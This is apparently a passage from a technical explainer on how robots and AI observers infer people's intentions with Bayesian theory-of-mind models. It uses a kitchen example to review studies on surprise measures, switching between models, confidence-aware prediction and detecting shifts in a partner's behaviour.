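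As soon as the first door opened, people recognised that the actor wanted the red gem, although they knew the actor could no longer reach it. The model made the same inference, but the softmax model shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the actor could still reach without a key. In the soup kitchen, the 0-or-1 checks would cause a similar error, because they rule out any intention that has become impossible, even if the actor hasn't noticed.

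In a second task, the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It spells "cwoer" when it means "cower". People understood this at once, but the softmax model rated "cower" and "power" equally likely until the actor corrected the mistake. Across all the examples, the new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 in the word task. Alanqary and colleagues fitted every model's settings separately to each example, so all the correlations somewhat overstate how well the models match people's inferences.

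The softmax did slightly better than the new model when the only mistakes were unplanned actions. It also matched people well in the word task when a planning mistake took only one or two moves to undo, probably because random error can explain such brief mistakes. A simple likelihood can therefore account for short mistakes, but long or irreversible ones require a better planner.

That planner can still use a fixed-probability likelihood, as the model of Alanqary and colleagues does. Their model is more robust because its predictions come from a planner that makes human mistakes, but the model has to consider many possible plans, which takes much more computation than one route search.

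### People also project their knowledge

Observers with a good theory of mind sometimes make the similarity assumption too. In *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) showed viewers recordings of people walking through a maze with four exits, each leading to a different destination. The viewers could always see which exit led where. Some of the walkers also knew this, but others had to look at an exit to find out where it led. At several points, the viewers said which destination they thought the walker wanted, or that they didn't know.

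The viewers mostly chose the destination behind the nearest exit, even after a walker had looked at two exits and turned away, a strong sign that the walker was still searching. Only 4.7% of their answers were "I do not know". A second group, which first had to say whether the walker knew the exits, gave that answer 14.9% of the time. Even then, no more than 55% of that group ever said that the walker didn't know the exits.

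In the two recordings of a searching walker, the first group's answers correlated at 0.95 and 0.85 with a model in which the walker knew everything, but only at 0.30 and 0.62 with a model in which the walker had to search. Pöppel and Kopp think earlier studies found people closer to ideal reasoning because participants had to rate every possibility, which encourages more careful thought.

A later experiment, reported in *Less Egocentric Biases in Theory of Mind* (Pöppel, Kopp and Marsella, 2021), found that observers' tendency to predict an actor's behavior from their own knowledge depends on the options the actor has. A character searches for a book in a house with three bookshelves. It finds nothing on the first shelf and must choose between the other two, the farther of which holds the book. Only some of the 242 participants could see the book there. When the two shelves were almost equally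 far away, those who could see the book were more likely to predict that the character would go straight to it. When the book's shelf was much farther away, seeing the book made no significant difference to their predictions.

People may think harder about what the character knows when a wrong guess would make it walk a long way. Or they may simply expect it to go to the nearest shelf, which gives the same answer with less thought. A route search that uses the true layout has neither safeguard and assumes that the character knows where the book is, however far away the shelf is.

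### Lowering α

The simplest remedy is to use an α that fits the partner. The observer can often estimate it during the task, because an intention becomes clear once the cook picks something up. If the cook takes a plate, the observer can count how many of the steps before that its planner would have predicted for the plate intention. If half of them match, α should be 0.5, and each match then favors an intention over one that predicted a different step by a factor of five instead of 45.

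In the loop, this reduces the odds wrongly favouring onions to 5 or 25 to one. After the swap, the observer would still favour the wrong item by 3,125 to one. A lower α makes the observer less confident, so it recovers sooner if other evidence, such as the contents of the pot, supports the right intention. Chan and colleagues compared the biased models only with a softmax at β = 10, so their results don't show how much a lower β would have helped.

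### Planning with the actor's knowledge

*Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, by Persiani and Hellström, describes an AI system that manages a building and tries to predict where a person in a hallway is going. The system knows which doors are locked, but the person may not. If the person walks towards a locked door without fetching the key, they probably think it is open. A system that predicted the person's plan from its own knowledge would rule out that destination.

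In the kitchen, the observer can keep a second map, which it updates only when the cook could have seen a change, and run the same route search on it. After the swap, the five steps match the plates instead of the onions, and the odds become 180 million to one in favor of the plates, which is correct. The full model in the food-truck experiments used the student's knowledge in the same way.

If the observer doesn't know whether the cook noticed the swap, it should search on both maps and give each a probability. A cook who wants a plate and missed the swap takes the same five steps as one who wants an onion and saw it. If both items were equally likely at first, the odds that the cook wants the plate are the odds that the cook missed the swap. The observer can't tell the two cases apart from the walk, but it probably can from the cook's reaction on arriving at the onions.

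### Keeping a library of actor types

An observer that doesn't know how its partner differs from it can consider several types of actor at once. For the cook in the loop, one type might take the shortest route and another might always walk clockwise. The observer predicts one action for each combination of type and intention, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that share an intention.

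If all four combinations start out equally likely, the onions lead by only about two to one after three steps, because the clockwise type could be going to either item. After five steps, the plates lead by about 45 to one, because a cook of either type who wanted an onion would have stopped at the onions. The observer is also at least 97% sure that the cook walks clockwise, and it can keep this belief for the next trip, since habits usually last longer than intentions. With three types and twelve intentions, it needs 36 short searches per step, still far less work than full planning. Each added type makes more behaviour compatible with every intention, so a large library of types can leave the observer unsure when a simpler observer would have been right.

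Persiani and Hellström use a broader version of this idea. Their observer considers combinations of a goal, a set of beliefs and a model of what actions do, and favours those in which the observed actions belong to a nearly optimal plan. On nine standard planning problems with four possible goals each, it found the right goal 93% of the time after seeing 30% of the actions, and 94% after seeing 50% or 70%.

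These tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar types of actor, because Persiani and Hellström used the same model of actions' effects throughout. They also created the observer's first guess about the actor's beliefs by adding random errors to the actor's actual beliefs. The method performed poorly on long sequences of actions when it had no stored examples to start from.

The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* learns its library from the recorded play of other artificial agents. A network condenses each recording into a few numbers, and a clustering method groups similar ones into types. The agent then practises with simulated partners of each type. This is a form of ad hoc teamwork, cooperation with a teammate whose behaviour the agent doesn't know in advance.

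During a game, each type assigns probabilities to the partner's next action. After the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's weight by the probability that type gave to the action, raised to the power η. It then mixes the weights with a uniform distribution. When η is 1, this is Bayes' rule followed by the switching rule for changing intentions, applied to types. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the mixing step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

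The table shows average scores with simulated partners that were new to all the agents. One comparison agent also trained with generated partners but didn't sort them into types, and the other trained directly with the original population.

| Kitchen | Library of types | Generated partners, no types | Original population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
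| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The small lead over the original population in "ring" is well within the margin of error. In "forced", the agent with a library did worse, probably because unhelpful practice partners kept it from completing many soups during training. In a study with 119 people in three of the kitchens, the agent with a library scored significantly higher than both rivals. The comparison is good evidence for using a library, though the agents also differed in how they learned to respond to a partner.

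The library helps only with partners who resemble one of its types. The mixing rule guarantees that the agent will predict a partner almost as well as the best sequence of types would have, but if every type predicts the partner badly, the agent may too. Even a type that predicts well may not lead the agent to the right response.

### Learning from the partner

Data from the partner can correct errors that no type in the library covers. But a complete model of the partner's behaviour needs a lot of data, and a robot that has just met someone has no recordings of that person. Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 time steps of recorded play per kitchen and still got a poor model in two of the five kitchens.

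The observer can start with its usual planner and learn only a few numbers, such as the length of a normal pause, the value of α, and how often the partner takes each of two equally short routes. Suppose the partner has gone clockwise eight times out of ten when both directions were equally short. The observer adds one imaginary observation in each direction, so that it doesn't become certain after a few trips, and estimates the probability of clockwise as 9/12, or 0.75. With α at 0.9, it would then give the clockwise step a probability of 0.675 and the counterclockwise step 0.225.

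Such estimates can become outdated, because partners learn too. In the games that Carroll and colleagues recorded, people got used to an agent's fixed route and began keeping out of its way. The observer should give recent trips more weight than old ones, especially early on, when the partner is still getting used to the observer.

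## Detecting a failing model and switching to another

A second map, a library of actor types and a record of the partner's habits all take extra computation or data, which is wasted if the partner acts much as the observer would. The observer can instead start with the simplest model and look for another only when the partner's actions stop fitting it. The posterior doesn't show when this happens, because it only compares intentions with each other.

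### Measuring surprise

The total that Bayes' rule divides by is the probability the whole model gave to the action:

P(a) = Σ_i P(a | i) × P(i)

Here P(i) is the observer's belief just before the action. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability:

S₁(a) = −ln P(a)

If the observer is sure of the intention and α is 0.9, a match has a surprise of 0.11 and a miss has a surprise of 3.91. The surprise of a sequence is the sum over its actions. The observer already needs P(a) for Bayes' rule, so measuring surprise takes almost no extra computation.

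Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, compare this measure with another that considers how much more probable the model's favourite action was:

S₂(a) = ln(1 + P_max − P(a))

P_max is the highest probability the model gave to any action. The two measures differ most when several actions are equally good. Suppose up and left both lead to the onions by a shortest route, and the observer splits α equally between them. Each has a probability of 0.45, so S₁ is 0.80 whichever the cook takes. If the cook crosses a large open floor without wasting a step, the total of S₁ would still reach 20 in 26 steps. S₂ is 0 at every step, because no other action was more probable.

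S₂ doesn't help if the likelihood breaks the tie. An observer that predicts only up gives left a probability of 0.02, so if the cook steps left, S₁ is 3.91 and S₂ is 0.63, the same as for a step in a senseless direction. S₂ also can't detect the failure of a model that assigns equal probability to all six actions, because its S₂ is 0 whatever the cook does, although it predicts nothing.

### A surprise trace in the kitchen

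In the earlier example, a cook wants a plate after someone has secretly swapped the plates and the onions. The cook walks five steps left to where the plates used to be, finds onions, and walks back to the right, where the plates now are. The observer assumes the cook knows the true layout. It considers only the onions and the plates as possible goals, starts with equal belief in each, and keeps a plain running tally.

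| Step | Direction | Probability the model gave it | Surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Left | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 3 to 5 | Left | 0.90 | 0.11 each | 1.22 |
| 6 to 8 | Right | 0.02 | 3.91 each | 12.96 |
| 9 | Right | 0.02 | 3.89 | 16.85 |
| 10 | Right | 0.04 | 3.24 | 20.09 |

Surprise stays low for the first five steps, even though the observer is wrong about the cook's intention, because the steps fit a walk to the onions perfectly. It rises only when the cook turns round. The cook who goes to the sink, whose intention is missing from the observer's list, also causes no surprise on the way.

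A model in which the cook learns of the swap only on seeing the onions would total 1.75 over the same ten steps. Not knowing at first which item the cook wants contributes 0.69, and the ten matches contribute the rest.

The observer could also explain the walk as a change of mind. If it allows the intention to switch with probability 0.05 at each step, the total is only 5.1, because it soon decides that the cook has given up on the onions and now wants a plate. It is right about the intention from then on, but it never finds out that the cook was mistaken about the layout, so it will misread the next such mistake too. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues faces a similar ambiguity. It knows many but not all of the ways to make each recipe, so a person who cooks a familiar dish in an unfamiliar way can seem to have changed recipes.

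### The switching algorithm

Pöppel and Kopp's observer has several models of what the actor might know, but runs only one at a time. It starts with the simplest and adds up the surprise of each action. When the total passes a threshold of 20, it scores every model on all the actions so far and keeps the one with the lowest total, which may be the current one. After each re-scoring, it raises the threshold by half (to 30, then 45, and so on) so that an actor whom no model explains well doesn't cause constant re-scoring. With S₂, the starting threshold is 1.5.

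In the kitchen trace, the observer would re-score its models after the tenth step, find totals of 20.09 and 1.75, and switch to the model in which the cook didn't know about the swap.

A threshold of 20 would be too low for a whole episode in the soup kitchen, because surprise accumulates even when the model is correct. If the cook follows the prediction exactly 90% of the time, the average surprise is 0.49 per step, and the total passes 20 after about 41 of the 400 steps. A designer could subtract the expected 0.49 at each step, or add up the surprise from only the most recent steps.

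### The maze study

To test the algorithm, Pöppel and Kopp recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through six small mazes. This produced 687 complete runs under three conditions, which differed in what people could see:

- **No uncertainty:** the whole maze and a single exit.
- **Exit unknown:** the whole maze and four exits, each of which revealed its colour only when the figure had a clear line of sight to it. People had to find the exit of a given colour.
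- **Layout unknown:** a single exit, but only the parts of the maze within three squares of the figure.

People took less direct routes when they were uncertain. More than 83% of runs were within 20% of the shortest possible length when people had no uncertainty, compared with about 32% when they didn't know the layout and under 8% when they didn't know which exit was which.

Each condition has a matching simple model. The simplest assumes that the person knows everything, so the observer infers only which exit they want. Another adds the 24 possible arrangements of the four colours. The third assumes that the person knows the exits but treats every unseen square as open floor. The full model covers all these possibilities. All four models use a softmax likelihood with a rationality parameter of 1.5. The table shows the average total of S₁ per run.

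| Model | No uncertainty | Exit unknown | Layout unknown | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows everything | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 |
| Person may not know the exits | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| Person doesn't know the layout | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 |

The totals depend on the length of a run, so they are best compared within a column. Each simple model did much better than the other two in its own condition and failed in at least one other condition. For example, the model that assumes the person knows everything was the best of the three in its own condition but the worst when people had to search for their exit. Under that model, people know where their exit is, so they have no reason to walk up to a different one and turn away.

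The full model avoided the worst failures, but had twice the surprise of the simplest model when people did know everything. It spreads probability over so many combinations of goals and knowledge that it rarely makes a firm prediction, which S₁ penalises and S₂ mostly doesn't. The full model did better than the simplest in 39% of runs when Pöppel and Kopp used S₁, and in 55% when they used S₂.

Two of the recorded runs show how quickly the algorithm reacts. In one, a person who could see only nearby squares headed straight for the exit and ran into a wall. The first 17 moves were optimal, and the observer switched to the right model after the 19th. In the other, a person searching for an exit looked at the wrong one and turned away at the 34th move. The correct model still had a worse total score than its rivals until the 64th move, because the rivals had predicted the early moves better.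 Scoring the whole history therefore slows switching for the same reason that a running tally makes beliefs about intentions hard to change.

### Scoring in hindsight

The switching observer has the lowest average in every column, but its score leaves out mistakes it made before switching. When it changes models, it replaces its total with the new model's total for the same actions. In the kitchen trace, its score would drop from 20.09 to 1.75 at the tenth step, even though it had failed to predict five steps in a row.

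Pöppel and Kopp's comparisons confirm that this affects the reported averages. Pöppel and Kopp note that the switching observer's total equals that of whichever model it ends on. They also give the share of runs in which each model did at least as well as each other model, so the ties can be worked out. The switching observer tied with the simplest model in 46% of runs, with the model for unknown exits in 32%, and with the model for unknown layouts in 22%, which together account for every run. If the observer had kept its earlier mistakes in the total, it would hardly ever have tied with any model in the runs where it switched.

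The averages therefore measure how well the finally chosen model explains a completed run. This is a fair way to interpret past behaviour, but the other four models were scored on how well the observer predicted each move before seeing it. A fair comparison would record each action's surprise under the model in use at the time and not revise that value later.

Without uncertainty, the switching observer would still beat the full model if its early mistakes were counted. It re-scored its models only 0.29 times per run on average, so even if each re-scoring had removed 30 points, counting them would raise its average by less than 9, and its lead is 16. When the exit was unknown, its lead was only 0.09, and it ended on a different model from the one it started with in almost 90% of runs, so counting its early mistakes would almost certainly put the full model ahead. When the layout was unknown,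 it led by 12 and re-scored 1.57 times per run, so either could come out ahead.

The study also measured how well the observer predicted actions, not whether it inferred the right exit. Pöppel and Kopp argue that good predictions in these mazes require a reasonably accurate idea of the person's mental state. But in a corridor, the predicted next step may be the same for every exit. Some people with limited information also happened to take the best route, and the algorithm then chose a model that explained their moves well but wrongly assumed they knew everything.

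The experimenters knew which exit each person had to find, so they could have checked how much probability each model assigned to that exit. *Data and Analysis for: Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Pöppel, 2018) contains the recordings and code, so others could still run this check and score the predictions as they were made.

Tuning is a smaller concern. Pöppel and Kopp based the threshold on part of the data from the condition without uncertainty, chose the rationality parameter using samples from all three conditions, and then reported results for all 687 runs. This probably made little difference, since they tuned only two settings, had hundreds of runs, and found similar results over a range of thresholds. Testing on people whose data weren't used for tuning would have been cleaner.

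### Why the speed-up shrank from 553 to 28

The 553-fold difference in time between the full model and the simplest comes from Pöppel and Kopp's original 2018 paper. In the extended 2019 version, the difference is 27.6-fold. The full model's time hardly changed, going from about 42 milliseconds per action to 33, assuming the 2019 times are also per action. The simplest model became 16 times slower, going from 0.076 milliseconds to 1.2.

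The probable reason is how the program stored distances. A model that uses the true layout can calculate the distance between two squares once and look it up afterwards. A model in which the person discovers the maze gradually can't reuse distances as easily, so Pöppel and Kopp cleared them after every run for the 2019 comparison. The 2018 paper doesn't mention clearing them, so the simplest model presumably reused distances from earlier runs.

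Both ratios are correct, but they apply to different situations. A robot that works in the same kitchen every day can store the distances it has calculated, so its speed-up would be closer to the larger ratio. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to calculate its distances first. A quoted speed-up therefore means little unless the reader knows which calculations the program did beforehand. The speed-up also depends on the surprise measure, since the 2019 ratio rises to 61 with S₂.

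The speed advantage of switching over the full model was steadier, at about 21 times in 2018 and 13 times in 2019. It also matters more to a designer who needs to handle all three conditions, which the simplest model can't do alone. However, people took about 0.59 seconds per move, so every model was fast enough for this task.

The average time also obscures the slower steps, on which the switching observer re-scores the whole history with every model. Its time averaged 2.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10.9 milliseconds. A robot that must respond within a fixed time needs to allow for the slowest step. Pöppel and Kopp suggest re-scoring only the actions that caused surprise, or trying the models in a fixed order, which would also help if there were many more models.

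### Testing whether the model could have produced the actions

The model with the lowest surprise may still be bad, since all the models may be bad. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test a model without comparing it to any other, by asking whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from it.

At every step, their algorithm draws imaginary actions from the model's probabilities and adds them to a set of artificial histories. It then scores these histories and the real one. It fits a smooth curve, which can be lopsided, to the artificial scores and uses it to calculate an approximate p-value, a measure of how unusual the real score would be if the model were correct. It rejects the model if the p-value is below 0.01.

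One of the scores divides the probability of each observed action by that of the most probable action, then averages over the history. Like S₂, it doesn't penalise ties. For the fixed-probability likelihood, a match scores 1 and a miss about 0.02, so the average nearly equals the match rate. A designer can then count misses instead of running the simulation. With α at 0.9, a correct model would miss at least four steps out of ten with probability 0.013, and at least five with probability 0.0016. In the kitchen trace, the onion intention missed five of ten, so the observer should reject the idea that the cook was fetching an onion throughout.

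Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which agents followed random sequences of action probabilities. The model being tested was correct half the time. With most combinations of scores, the algorithm's decisions were right at nearly 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. A score that compared only the overall frequencies of actions did badly, because all the random agents used each action about equally often in the long run.

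When the observed agents adapted to what others did, the algorithm usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. It relies only on observed behaviour, so it can't detect errors in a model's predictions about situations that never occur. When the observing agent chose its own actions at random, it provoked a wider range of responses, and the algorithm rejected many more of the wrong models. In the kitchen, an observer that always keeps out of its partner's way never learns whether its model correctly predicts what the partner does when blocked.

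The test takes under 10 milliseconds per step, but it is stricter than a designer usually needs. With enough steps, it will reject the fixed-probability likelihood for almost any cook, even one whose intentions the observer ranks correctly. The designer should instead check whether the match rate has fallen too low to be useful. Testing after every step also gives many chances for a false alarm, so a single p-value below 0.01 in a long episode is weak evidence that the model is failing.

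### Estimating confidence in the model

An observer can also respond gradually to poor predictions, without accepting or rejecting the model outright. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small drone flying around a walking person. It treats the rationality parameter of the softmax likelihood as a measure of confidence in the model rather than a trait of the person. For example, a person who walks around a puddle that the drone can't see is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational under the drone's model.

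The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of the parameter and updates them with Bayes' rule after each movement. Between updates, it mixes in a little of a uniform distribution, as the switching rule does for intentions. When the person no longer moves as predicted, low values become more probable, so the predictions spread over more of the room and the drone leaves more space.

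The same method works with α. Suppose the kitchen observer starts by giving equal probability to α being 0.9, 0.5 or 1/6. After the first five steps of the trace, which all match the onions, it is about 95% sure that α is 0.9. After the five steps back, the probability of 0.9 has fallen below 1% and that of 0.5 has risen to 94%, so each further match counts for much less than before.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone flying past them. They compared the adaptive version with one fixed at high confidence and one fixed at low confidence.

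| What the drone's model lacked | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill that people avoided | Greatest with adaptive confidence | Shortest with adaptive confidence |
| One of the person's destinations | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive confidence |

Estimating confidence therefore did no harm when the model was right, and improved safety or speed when the model was wrong. The walks were recordings, so the people couldn't react to the drone. The two fixed settings were also extremes (0.05 and 10), and a well-chosen value between them might have done nearly as well as estimating confidence.

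Low confidence makes the drone cautious, but the drone still doesn't know about the spill or where the person is going. Caution is enough for a robot that only has to avoid collisions. A kitchen assistant also has to know what to fetch, so when it loses confidence in its model, it needs another model or a safe default task. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when confidence drops, which would combine the two approaches.

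Later work has made these predictions faster. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep a joint belief about a person's goal and the rationality parameter, then simulate many possible future paths in parallel on a graphics processor. This produces 125 predictions per second, about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, and lets a robot navigate among several people. The speed-up applies to predicting where people will be, which a kitchen observer that only infers intentions doesn't need to do. Updating three values of α for each of twelve intentions takes only 36 likelihoods per action.

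### How quickly an observer can detect a change

A partner can also start to behave differently in the middle of a task. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two robot arms sharing a small workspace. One arm tried to move an object while the other helped, competed, blocked it or did almost nothing. At a random moment, the second arm switched to another of these behaviours. Across 1,200 episodes, detecting the switch reduced later collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode.

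All the detectors found every change within five steps. Within three steps, or 150 milliseconds, a Bayesian theory-of-mind filter caught 30% of changes. A classical change-point method, which looks for a sudden shift in a network's prediction errors, caught 58%. The best detector, a trained network that combines prediction errors with a memory of recent behaviour, caught 86%. Prediction error was a clear signal because this network's error in predicting the other arm's action more than doubled at a change.

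The trained network had an advantage because it had learned from labelled examples of the same twelve kinds of change. Its speed also made little difference to safety in this task. Average collisions ranged only from 0.99 to 1.29 across all the detectors, so having some way to notice a change mattered much more than having the fastest one.
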